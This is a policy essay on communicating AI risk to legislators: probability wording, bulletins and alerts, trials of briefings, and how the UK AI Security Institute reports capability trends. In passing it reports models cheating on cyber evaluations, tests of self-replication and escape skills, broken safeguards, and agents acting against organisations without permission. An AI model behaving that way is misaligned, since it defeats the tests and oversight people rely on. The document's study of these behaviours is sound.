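In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, meant a probability of about 65 per cent. A State Department official told Kent he had taken the phrase to mean a much lower probability. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

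More recent experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found similar misunderstandings among people in 24 countries who read sentences from the UN's climate panel. Readers tended to interpret the panel's terms as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. They came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words. Most of these readers were members of the public. Ministers may do better, but Kent's official misread the estimate despite being a professional.

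To reduce this problem, Defence Intelligence developed the yardstick that gives British analysts their fixed ranges in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and analysts across the intelligence community now use an updated version. The bands below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The last column is simple arithmetic that bulletin writers can use to check their own record.

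| Term | Probability | Out of 20 such judgements, about how many should prove right |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | 0 or 1 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 2 to 4 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 5 to 7 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | 8 or 9 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 11 to 15 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 16 to 18 |
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | 19 or 20 |

The bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 52 per cent has to choose the band above or the band below. Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and "63 per cent" would look more precise than it is. An AI safety body does have some quantitative data, so it should report a test result as a count, such as 3 successes in 10 attempts, and keep the yardstick for judgements about the future or the real world.

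"Could", "may" and "might" are not on the scale. The guidance warns against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but are unclear.

Probability is also separate from analytical confidence, which analysts rate as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on how good the information is, how carefully they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Because AI changes so quickly, a forecast about next year's models will seldom deserve a high rating. The phrase "highly uncertain" in AISI's November letter could mean either low odds or poor evidence. The intelligence rules would have required AISI to give a probability, a date and a confidence rating.

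The National Cyber Security Centre's assessments of AI and cyber threats show the benefits and limits of the yardstick. Those published in January 2024 and May 2025 both used its terms and stated the period they covered. The later one judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyberattacks more effective, up to 2027. Bengio and colleagues reported this as a judgement with "95-100% confidence". They got the numbers about right but turned a probability into a confidence rating, so a reader who knew the system would think the centre had vouched for the strength of its evidence. A busy MP could certainly make the same mistake as these three specialists. A bulletin can help prevent it by stating probability and confidence on separate lines.

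A warning issued with a probability can reach the public without one. In November 2026 The Straits Times reported that the centre had said Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. People prepare for floods that have a 1 per cent chance each year, so an infrastructure operator can infer almost nothing about the odds from "be prepared".

### Sending alerts between issues

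A quarterly schedule will sometimes miss the most important event of the quarter by weeks. In April 2026, the month in which Anthropic announced Mythos, two British ministers wrote an open letter about cyber threats. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders that a new generation of models was becoming able to find weaknesses, work that used to require rare expertise. An open letter suits a warning that thousands of companies need. For its own list of readers, a safety body can send a shorter alert, under rules that it has written down beforehand. It might send one when:

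- a model completes a listed test for the first time
- a measurement comes out at least twice as high as the trend predicted
- testers find a serious weakness in a model already on sale, and the developer cannot fix it within a week
- an AI agent acts against real people or organisations without permission

The comparison with the trend keeps ordinary progress from triggering alerts. If the body sent an alert every time the figure doubled, it would send one about every five months at the faster rate, and readers would learn nothing that the regular issues had not led them to expect.

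An alert should include what triggered it, what readers can do now, and when the next update will come, but it does not need a full explanation. AISI took a week to publish its account of the agents that had acted against outside organisations in July 2026. After warning the people affected, it could have sent a three-sentence alert to a closed list the next day. When the matter is over, the body should send a closing note, even if the danger turned out to be small.

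### A specimen issue

The example below uses the half-hour result from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The earlier issue, the forecast and the decision about contracts are invented.

> **Quarterly AI bulletin, February 2026**  AI agents can now reliably complete some coding tasks that ...

The last figure comes from tripling half an hour twice. The sentence states the assumption behind it because, under the intelligence standards, analysts should separate what they know from what they assume. The forecast has a probability and a date, so anyone can check it in February 2027.

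### How bulletins fail

Writers with a page to fill will be tempted to promote minor results, and people stop opening a bulletin that often contains nothing new. When nothing important has changed, the body should send two lines confirming that the last issue still stands. This keeps the bulletin on schedule and takes ten seconds to read. Timing also matters, because an issue that reaches MPs in August will probably be under several hundred other emails by September.

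Alerts can lose their effect even when every one is justified. If the body warns only of events that have a 20 per cent chance of happening, about four in five of those events will not happen. Readers will remember these warnings as false alarms if they were given no probability. A label such as "highly unlikely (10–20%), but very costly" lets them judge the record fairly. Once a year, the body should publish that record, including every forecast that has come due. If it called 20 events likely and only five happened, it was overconfident, and readers should know that before the next alert.

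Errors in a bulletin last longest when nobody rechecks old issues. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) dates the February 2026 edition 3 February 2025, almost certainly a typing error, and the page still had that date after an update in June 2026. That mistake does little harm, but an outdated doubling time could distort a budget. An official who used a doubling time of eight months in a plan in December 2025 needs to know that AISI now gives a shorter figure, and whether it changed because progress sped up or because AISI's earlier measurement was wrong. The correction should go to everyone who received the original, in the next issue at the latest, and show the old and new figures side by side. The body should also keep the original issue unaltered in its archive, so that a committee can later check what its members were told and when.

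## Finding out whether a briefing informed anyone

If a clerk asks members a month after a briefing what a model's success rate was, a correct answer doesn't show that they learned it at the briefing, because they may have read the figure in a newspaper since. To find out what the briefing added, a safety body has to compare members who attended with similar members who did not, or compare the same members before and after. Researchers have run such comparisons with American legislators and Brazilian mayors, and one of the comparisons used emails about AI.

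### Measures from attendance to votes

A body can look for a briefing's effects at seven points, listed here roughly in the order in which they would appear.

| Measure | How to collect it | What else could explain a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | A list at the door | Members were already interested |
| Recall | A short quiz some weeks later | Press coverage, or earlier knowledge |
| Accuracy of belief | Members estimate a quantity, and the body compares it with the best evidence | Press coverage, or lucky guesses |
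| Requests for more | A count of follow-up questions and meetings | A keen member of staff, or an event in the news |
| Questions in the chamber | A search of the official record | Party tactics, lobbyists or letters from constituents |
| Wording of bills | A search of drafts for facts from the briefing | Other people who helped to write the bill |
| Votes | The published voting lists | Party discipline, deals or local interests |

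The later measures matter more, but they are harder to credit to a briefing because other people and events have had more time to affect them. The effect also shrinks at each step. Suppose 60 members attend, 12 of them learn a new fact, and three of those 12 each ask a question about it in the chamber. If members normally ask about 20 questions on AI in a month, chance alone will move the total up or down by four or five, so nobody could detect the three extra questions in the count.

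A member who quotes an AISI finding in a speech may not have learned anything from it. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking*, found that Congress mostly uses scientific information to support positions it already holds. Votes are even weaker evidence of learning, because a member can understand a briefing perfectly and still vote against what its evidence supports. Californian legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research* said that political calculation often outweighed research, especially on controversial issues.

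Feedback forms are easy to collect, but they measure what readers thought of a briefing rather than what they learned from it. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* describes a test in which state policymakers found four styles of policy brief on the same research understandable and credible, but disagreed about which were useful. Readers' ratings can help a body choose a format, but only a quiz will show whether anyone misunderstood the findings.

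### Emails and attention

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six versions at random, with an invitation to a webinar (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some versions told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave factual information with a fact sheet, and the control version only introduced the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics.

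*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) measured legislators' engagement by counting clicks, registrations and attendance at the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 3 in 100 legislators responded to the control email, a 34 per cent rise would bring that to about 4 in 100.

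Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, although those with fewer probably needed the help more. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI also responded more. Nobody asked the legislators what they had learned, so neither result measures understanding. A vivid story about one wrongful arrest could attract many clicks and still leave readers with a poor idea of how often such errors happen.

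For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed state legislators about harmful childhood experiences such as maltreatment. Some emails included the economic cost to the legislator's own state, some gave only local figures on how common the problem was, and some gave national figures. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports that the local economic data increased engagement only among Democrats. A politically impartial body should therefore check its results by party, since an average can hide a difference between them.

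### Briefings and beliefs

The best evidence that a single session can change what politicians believe comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a national convention in 2016. They randomly chose 881 to invite to an optional session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor presented the findings of several trials for 30 minutes, took questions for 15, and gave the mayors a printed summary. Of those invited, 37.9 per cent attended.

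Younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend, so comparing mayors who came with those who stayed away would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and adjusted for the share who came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors had been invited. Attending the session had raised the use of reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7 per cent. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about zero to 21 points.

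The effect on beliefs was clearer. The instructor had put the letters' effect on tax compliance at 12 per cent. In municipalities whose mayors had not attended the session, officials' estimates were off by about seven points on average. A mayor's attendance reduced the error by 1.4 points, or a fifth. Tax officials who had not attended themselves also became more accurate, which suggests that mayors had passed the information on. The researchers could not rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have led as many mayors to send letters.

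In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would help in their municipality. Many of them then saw the result of a real study and made a second estimate. Researchers can express how far a person moves as a weight:

w = (new belief − old belief) / (evidence − old belief)

If a member thinks a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task, sees evidence for 60 per cent, and moves to 35 per cent, the weight given to the evidence is 15/40, or about 0.38. The Brazilian officials' average was almost the same, at 0.37 in the first round. But 28 per cent did not move and 15 per cent moved in the wrong direction. Some of these cases may be due to rounding, because officials could only answer in coarse steps.

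Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran a similar test on 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid workers and researchers. The policymakers began with higher hopes for the programmes than the researchers did and were more confident, though they knew less about the programmes. Participants as a whole changed their views more after good news than after bad. They also gave too little weight to the uncertainty in the evidence, and their final ranges were 31 per cent narrower than the evidence justified.

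Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news, so a safety body should not assume that its audience has one. But both teams found that people respond too little to differences in precision. Vivalt and Coville found that giving the sample size instead of a statistical range partly corrects this. For AI briefings, this supports telling members that a model succeeded "in 3 of 10 attempts" before telling them that its true success rate could be anywhere between 11 and 60 per cent.

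### Positions and bills

Adam Zelizer measured how information changed legislators' positions on bills. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, where he met with about 75 members to brief them and provided information about bills at random. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) notes that until then there had been little direct evidence that information affects legislators' support for a policy, even though many theories of legislatures assume it does.

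Changing one legislator's mind can also lead others to follow, as Zelizer (2019) concluded in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*. This helps a body that can brief only a few people, but it complicates measurement. If briefed members tell their colleagues what they heard, the comparison group changes too, and the briefing looks less effective than it was. One solution is to randomise topics instead of people. Zelizer did this in two later experiments by randomising which bills a bipartisan caucus discussed. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023) re-examined those experiments in *Talking*.

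Who delivers a message seems to affect how much it influences legislators. *Limits of Lobbying*, which reports four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, found that a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. The experiments took place in different sessions, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Like the staffer, AISI's testers have nothing to sell, but they work for the government, so opposition members may trust them less.

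A group at Penn State tested a longer kind of contact with Congress. Its Research-to-Policy Collaboration asks congressional offices what evidence they need, then arranges meetings with suitable researchers. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices made 79 requests for evidence in a pilot. This showed demand, but the project's leaders acknowledged in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the pilot had not shown better use of research in lawmaking. They went on to run a randomised trial.

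In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 offices to receive either this service or publicly available resources. About six months later, staff in the offices with the service rated research 7 per cent more valuable for understanding issues than staff in the other offices did. The researchers found no difference in how much the two groups valued research for shaping policy directly or for defending existing positions. In the six months after the service began, about 23 per cent more of the offices that received it introduced bills on children and families that contained research language.

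The bills are better evidence than the ratings, because staff who enjoyed the service may give polite answers about it. Yet research language in a bill could cite findings or only call for new studies, and a member can call for a study without having learned anything. The team that developed the service also ran the trial, so an independent repetition would be useful.

### What carries over to AI

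The Brazilian session lasted 45 minutes, about as long as a committee briefing, and still had a detectable effect more than a year later. This is encouraging for private briefings, and stronger evidence than any click count. But the mayors heard about a cheap, uncontroversial policy that they could adopt themselves. A backbench legislator who learns that AI safeguards are weak can do much less alone, so a briefing on AI may change beliefs just as much but have little effect on policy.

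The mayors' evidence was also more settled than much of the evidence about AI. Several trials had measured the effect of reminder letters, so the researchers could judge whether a mayor's belief about it was accurate. Nobody can yet do the same for a member's belief about whether AI will outpace human control. The body can still ask whether members know what its testers found, what they have not tested, and how far experts disagree. Members who leave more certain than the testers are have misunderstood the briefing, even if their forecast later proves right.

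The AI email test is closest in subject, but it is old and measured the weakest outcome. Schiff and Schiff sent the emails in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, when AI was new to many legislators. They found that legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical harms as in economic competition, but that may have changed. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff (2025) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine whether AI policy, which had looked bipartisan at first, was becoming partisan. If it is, legislators may start to judge a finding by which party it helps, and the 2021 test would not show that.

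### A trial with 60 members

Suppose AISI wants to know whether a briefing teaches members that the network in a simulated attack had no defenders. It expects 40 per cent of members to answer correctly without the briefing and hopes that 60 per cent will do so with it. A simple trial would brief half the members, chosen at random, and then ask everyone the question. The number it needs in each group is

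n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)²

n = 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04 ≈ 94.1

So AISI needs about 95 members in each group, or 190 in all. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, at 80 per cent. The second bracket measures how much the two groups' results vary by chance.

Few bodies brief 190 members. With 60 members, 30 in each group, the trial would have about a 35 per cent chance of detecting the same improvement. It would have an 80 per cent chance only if the briefing raised correct answers by about 34 percentage points, for example from 33 to 67 per cent. If AISI ran this smaller trial and detected no improvement, it could not conclude that the briefing had failed.

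It could instead brief all 60 members and test them before and after. Suppose 24 answer correctly beforehand and 36 afterwards, because 15 members switched from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. If nothing had affected their answers, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. If members switch at these rates, testing about 57 of them is enough for 80 per cent power. However, this method cannot separate the effect of the briefing from that of a newspaper article published the same week. Members may also learn from the first test what to listen for.

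Briefing members in random order deals with both problems. AISI draws lots to decide which 30 members it briefs in the first week and which 30 in the second. All 60 take the same quiz before the first briefing, between the two briefings, and after the second. Both halves are exposed to the news and take the first quiz, so if only the briefed half has improved by the middle quiz, the briefing is the most likely cause. If the second half catches up after its own briefing, AISI has seen the effect twice. It should draw the lots within each party, so that no party gets the information before another.

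More questions would also help. Suppose members' scores on a ten-question quiz typically vary by two points around the average, and the first quiz predicts the later ones fairly well (a correlation of 0.7). With 30 members in each half, the middle quiz then has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one point out of ten. A rise from 40 to 60 per cent on every question would be a difference of two points. This assumes that members learn independently. If ten of them sit in the same room, one good question can raise all their scores, and AISI will need more people.

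For a written bulletin, AISI could randomise the facts instead of the members. Each member's copy contains six of twelve facts, drawn at random, and the quiz covers all twelve. Sixty members give 360 answers on facts they received and 360 on facts they did not, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points if the answers are roughly independent. Straight after the quiz, each member receives the six facts missing from their copy. This method only suits facts that can wait a few days, which rules out a warning about an imminent launch.

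The quiz has to be short, because members who skip it have probably remembered the least, and their absence raises the average score. Penn State's *New survey measures the role of science in U.S. Congress* (2021) describes a 68-item questionnaire that researchers gave to 80 congressional staff. Ten questions at the end of a meeting already scheduled with members will get more replies. At least three should test the conditions and doubts, such as whether anyone had tested the model against an active security team, since members are more likely to forget those than the headline figure. The body could also make the average score one of its published targets.

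### Whether a government body should experiment on legislators

A legislature exists partly to check the government, but in a trial of briefings a government body would be studying how legislators change their minds. If AISI learned which wording changed votes, a minister could use that wording to pass a bill. Withholding information from some members, even for a week, could also look like favouritism. A member who discovered the trial afterwards would have good reason to distrust the next briefing.

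AISI can answer much of this by testing only understanding. The quiz would contain factual questions with agreed answers, and AISI would not record opinions, speeches or votes. Members would know about the trial beforehand and could decline to take part without missing the briefing. An adviser who works for Parliament could run the quiz and give AISI only totals, so that officials never saw how individual members answered. The trial in Congress is a partial precedent. A university ethics board approved it, and Crowley and colleagues told staff the purpose of the survey before the staff agreed to answer. The researchers also did no lobbying, which Penn State defines as trying to influence how lawmakers act on an issue.

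Informing is harder to separate from persuading than this reply suggests, because AISI chooses the facts. Members who remember that agents escaped a test will probably favour stricter rules than members who remember that safeguards improved. Parliament's adviser should therefore choose the quiz questions from the whole briefing, including facts that weaken the government's case, and publish them with the results.

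If members still object, AISI can test its wording on their staff instead. MPs employ thousands of staff, so AISI should be able to find 190 volunteers for the full trial, and staff read most of the briefing papers anyway. The result would not prove that members understand the same page, but a sentence that misleads half of their staff is unlikely to be clearer to members.

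## Publishing measurements of AI capability

The facts in a briefing, a bulletin or a quiz all come from measurements, which outsiders can check only if the safety body publishes them with their methods. AISI's broadest attempt at this is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which brought together two years of tests. Anyone who produces a similar report will face the same choices about what to test, whom to compare models with and how to show uncertainty. Ministers and journalists may also change the report's figures when they repeat them, as they did with AISI's best-known figure in 2026.

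### How AISI built the Trends Report

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 models, focusing on those released between 2022 and October 2025. It covered six subjects: cyber skills, chemistry and biology, the ability to work autonomously, skills that could help a model escape human control, safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion. It chose them mainly because they affect security and public safety, so a minister can learn little from the report about how well models do office work. AISI left out the models' names to show trends without ranking companies.

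AISI wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in chemistry and one in biology. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. AISI then reported that the best models beat the experts by up to 60 per cent. That figure is relative to the experts' score, so the models scored about 61 per cent in biology (38 × 1.6). A reader who added 60 points to 38 would think they scored 98 per cent. AISI printed the experts' scores in a caption, but a journalist in a hurry will probably copy only the headline.

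AISI graded cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Its glossary defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years in the job, a practitioner as someone with three to ten, and an expert as someone with at least ten. But AISI's executive summary described apprentice tasks as needing less than one year. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology then announced that a model had completed an expert task requiring "up to 10 years" of experience, which is the definition of a practitioner. These slips are small, but they affect the one part of the result that a lay reader can picture. A body can avoid them by writing a single page of definitions for everyone, including the press office, to copy from.

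Each model usually attempted each task ten times. AISI calculated a success rate for every task, such as 0.3 for three successes, and averaged these rates to get the model's score. It then drew "best-so-far" lines, which plot the highest score any model had reached by each date. These lines suit a report on security, because a serious attacker will look for the best model available. But they cannot fall, and they do not show how an ordinary model performs.

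On its chart, AISI placed each model at its original release date, even when it had tested a later and probably better version. Some early models therefore look stronger than they were at the time, which makes progress look slower. AISI disclosed this in an appendix. AISI can plot only the models it receives. When Anthropic withheld a model in September 2026, for example, the line could have stayed flat while frontier capability rose. An empty circle at the launch date of each untested model would show readers where data is missing.

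AISI listed several reasons why it may have underestimated what models can do, and it measured one of them. Its team spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached 25 per cent success with about 13 per cent of the computing budget that AISI's basic scaffold needed. These numbers are more useful to an official than a general warning that "results may underestimate capability", because they give a rough idea of how much a determined user could improve a model's performance in two weeks.

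### The position at the end of 2025, and what has changed

By mid-2025 the best models completed more than 40 per cent of software tasks that take a person an hour, compared with less than 5 per cent in late 2023. The AI Security Institute also ran 11 tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The best score rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent, though the institute cautioned that the tests were simplified versions of the real steps. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

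When a body reports success rates to a general audience, it should publish the percentage for each group, because a ratio of odds is easy to misread. In one biology study, people without scientific training tried to write a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those who used only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be about 1.18, which is a 54 per cent chance of success. That is 2.7 times the internet group's chance, so a headline that said "nearly five times as likely" would be wrong.

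The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since published newer results on several subjects. The main cyber figures come from its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* covered a further evaluation, which AISI published on 1 December. The other updates are on AISI's publications page.

| Subject | Trends Report, December 2025 | Later results from AISI |
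|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete | Over an hour at 50% success; doubling about every eight months | Doubling every 4.7 months at 80% success, with the newest models above that trend (May 2026) |
| Multi-step attacks on simulated networks | Low success beyond the first stage | Claude Mythos Preview completed two simulations, in 6 and 3 of 10 attempts (May); GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed a harder one (December) |
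| Safeguards | AISI broke those of every system it tested; the time an expert needed ranged from 10 minutes to over 7 hours in one comparison | An automated technique broke the best-defended systems (February) |
| Lag of open models behind closed ones | Four to eight months on general tests, from outside data | Four to seven months on cyber tasks (July) |

The table should not replace a second edition, because the two columns often come from different tests. For example, the four-to-eight-month lag combined an outside index of mathematics, coding and reasoning with METR's time horizons, while the July figure covers only cyber tasks. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show whether open models are catching up.

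AISI wrote in the report that it aimed to publish regular editions, but it gave no date. Its list of publications contained no second edition on 25 November 2026, and on 1 December the banner at the top of its website still advertised the first. AISI had published dozens of posts in the meantime, many of them on cyber skills. But a civil servant who wanted the current position on every subject would have had to piece it together from posts that used different models, tasks and computing limits.

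### Working out whether a change is real

The AI Security Institute calculated the uncertainty in each score with a standard formula:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks, which measures how widely they vary, and n is the number of tasks. Suppose a test has 20 tasks, a model scores 50 per cent on average, and s is 0.4 because the model nearly always completes some tasks and nearly always fails others. The standard error is 0.4/√20, or about 0.09. Allowing roughly two standard errors either way, the model's true average on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent. If the next model scores 55 per cent, the rise is little more than half a standard error, which is too small to show by itself that the new model is better at these tasks.

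Error bars for a formula like this usually extend one standard error either side of the estimate, so they will contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time. But many readers will take the ends of a bar as firm limits. AISI warned against reading much into small differences, and a body can make that warning harder to miss by drawing the 95 per cent range instead, though its charts will look less impressive.

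More attempts at the same tasks would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. A different 20 might have been easier or harder. In this example, raising the number of attempts at each task from 10 to 100 would cut the standard error only from 8.9 to about 8.7 percentage points, at ten times the cost. Testers would need 80 tasks to halve the standard error, and more if many were near-copies of one another, because the formula treats each task as independent.

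A tester can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same 20 tasks. The tester subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each task, which cancels out the task's difficulty, and applies the formula to the 20 differences. If their standard deviation is 0.15, the standard error of the difference is 0.15/√20, or about 3.4 points. A gap of seven points would then be strong evidence that one model is better at these tasks. With separate sets of 20 tasks, the gap would have to be about 25 points to be equally strong evidence. The five-point rise is too small in either case, but it would be worth investigating further if both models took the same tasks.

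Luck can also push up a best-so-far line. If eight models each had a true success rate of 50 per cent on the 20-task test and each took it ten times, the best of them would score about 53 per cent on average. The line would show three points of progress that had not happened. A body can guard against this by retesting any model that narrowly sets a record before redrawing the line.

### How eight months became four

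The most quoted figure in the Trends Report is that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles about every eight months. Within a year, at least five versions of that figure had appeared.

| Source | Doubling time | Success rate | What was growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, December 2025 | About 8 months, as an upper bound | 50% | Length of tasks in AISI's cyber tests, from early 2023 |
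| Kendall and Jarvis, April 2026 | 4 months | Not given | "Frontier model capabilities" |
| AI Security Institute, May 2026 | 4.7 months | 80% | Length of tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, from late 2024, with a computing limit |
| Narayan's statement to the Commons, September 2026 | 5 months | "Reliably" | Length of cyber tasks in AISI's tests, from late 2024 |
| ITPro, December 2026 | Under 5 months | Not given | Length of cyber tasks that AI could complete autonomously |

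In the main text of its report, AISI called the eight months in the first version an estimated upper bound, which means the true doubling time may be shorter and progress faster. The executive summary and the department's press release omitted this. AISI also wrote in the summary that "performance in some areas" was doubling every eight months. But performance usually means a success rate, and a model that already succeeds half the time can double its rate only once.

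In February 2026 AISI made a new estimate of 4.7 months, which it published in May. It used a stricter success rate of 80 per cent and allowed each model 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evidence is weaker for the longest tasks, because only six took a person eight hours or more and few people had been timed on those six. Experts had estimated, rather than timed, the length of most of the other tasks.

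AISI described the change in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration. The stricter success rate does not explain the change, because AISI wrote that the November estimate was eight months at both 50 and 80 per cent. The choice of period may explain part of it. The first estimate used models from 2023 onwards, while the second began in late 2024, when companies introduced models that reason step by step. Dropping two slower years would shorten the doubling time even if no new model had appeared. For example, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. AISI could have settled the matter by also publishing the doubling time in its November data for the later period alone.

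AI progress probably sped up, since several separate measurements agree. In its May post, the AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated that METR's results for software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above AISI's trend, and AISI wrote that it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

The ministers' letter was the weakest step in reporting the estimate. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that AISI assessed that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. They did not mention task length, a success rate or a range of error. They may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos, which AISI had just tested, but AISI had not yet published even its February estimate, so readers could not check the claim. The figure AISI later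 published was 4.7 months, which rounds to five, and four months was just outside its range. CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, later gave the figure as approximately five.

Over two years, a capability that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold, compared with 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. The change of subject matters even more. AISI had measured performance on self-contained hacking exercises, which cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. A company director who read that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling might reasonably have applied the figure to legal work or customer service.

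ITPro repeated both doubling times as background when it covered AISI's November letter to the Prime Minister, and added that the strongest models since February "are improving even faster". In May AISI had claimed only that two models had beaten the trend, and had left open whether a faster trend had begun. Inc. Russia's detailed account of the letter does not mention a doubling time, so ITPro's figures may have come from AISI's earlier work.

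AISI could have prevented much of this by giving every minister and press officer one approved sentence:

On AISI's self-contained cyber tasks, the task length that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time doubled about every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026.

The computing limit and the range of 4.1 to 5.0 can go in the next sentence. Anyone who shortens the first sentence must still choose what to delete, which is safer than guessing what the number meant.

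### Scoring rules and corrections

A test result depends on rules that headlines seldom mention. When AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it. The limit keeps models comparable, but AISI acknowledged that it also understates what they can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that raising such limits changes both how capable a model looks and how fast the frontier appears to move. Published doubling times should therefore include the computing limit used in the tests.

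It is harder to decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats. That same month, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts. It succeeds within the rules in 10, reaches the answer by a forbidden shortcut in 4 and fails in 6.

| Rule for the four attempts that cheated | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 10/20 | 50% |
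| Leave them out | 10/16 | 62.5% |
| Count them as successes | 14/20 | 70% |

Each rule has a reasonable use. The first score suits an employer who needs the work done properly. The third may suit a security official, because an attacker does not care whether a model cheats. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard.

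In June 2026, METR published three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed by scoring rule, and warned that the figures were not robust. It was right to publish all three, because a single value would have hidden how much the estimate depended on the scoring rule. A safety body should still choose its main rule before it sees the results and use that rule in every edition. Otherwise critics can fairly suspect that it chose the rule that gave the result it wanted.

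In March 2026 METR fixed its method for estimating time horizons, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A cut of 20 per cent turns a ten-hour horizon into eight hours. If horizons double every four months, that is about five and a half weeks of progress, so readers need to know both that the estimates fell noticeably and that the finding of rapid growth still holds. Values from METR's table of January 2026, which predates the fix, are still easy to find and quote.

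A revision follows from new data and needs no apology, whereas a correction follows from a mistake. AISI's change from 8 to 4.7 months was a revision. A correction should give the old figure, the new one, the cause and the effect on the conclusion, as in this invented notice:

> **Corrected on 10 June.** Because of an error in our analysis, our March report gave the newest time horizon as ten hours. The correct figure is eight. Growth over the previous 15 months was therefore about sixfold instead of eightfold, and the doubling time was 5.6 months instead of 5.0. We still conclude that growth is rapid. We have kept the original report in our archive and emailed everyone who received it.

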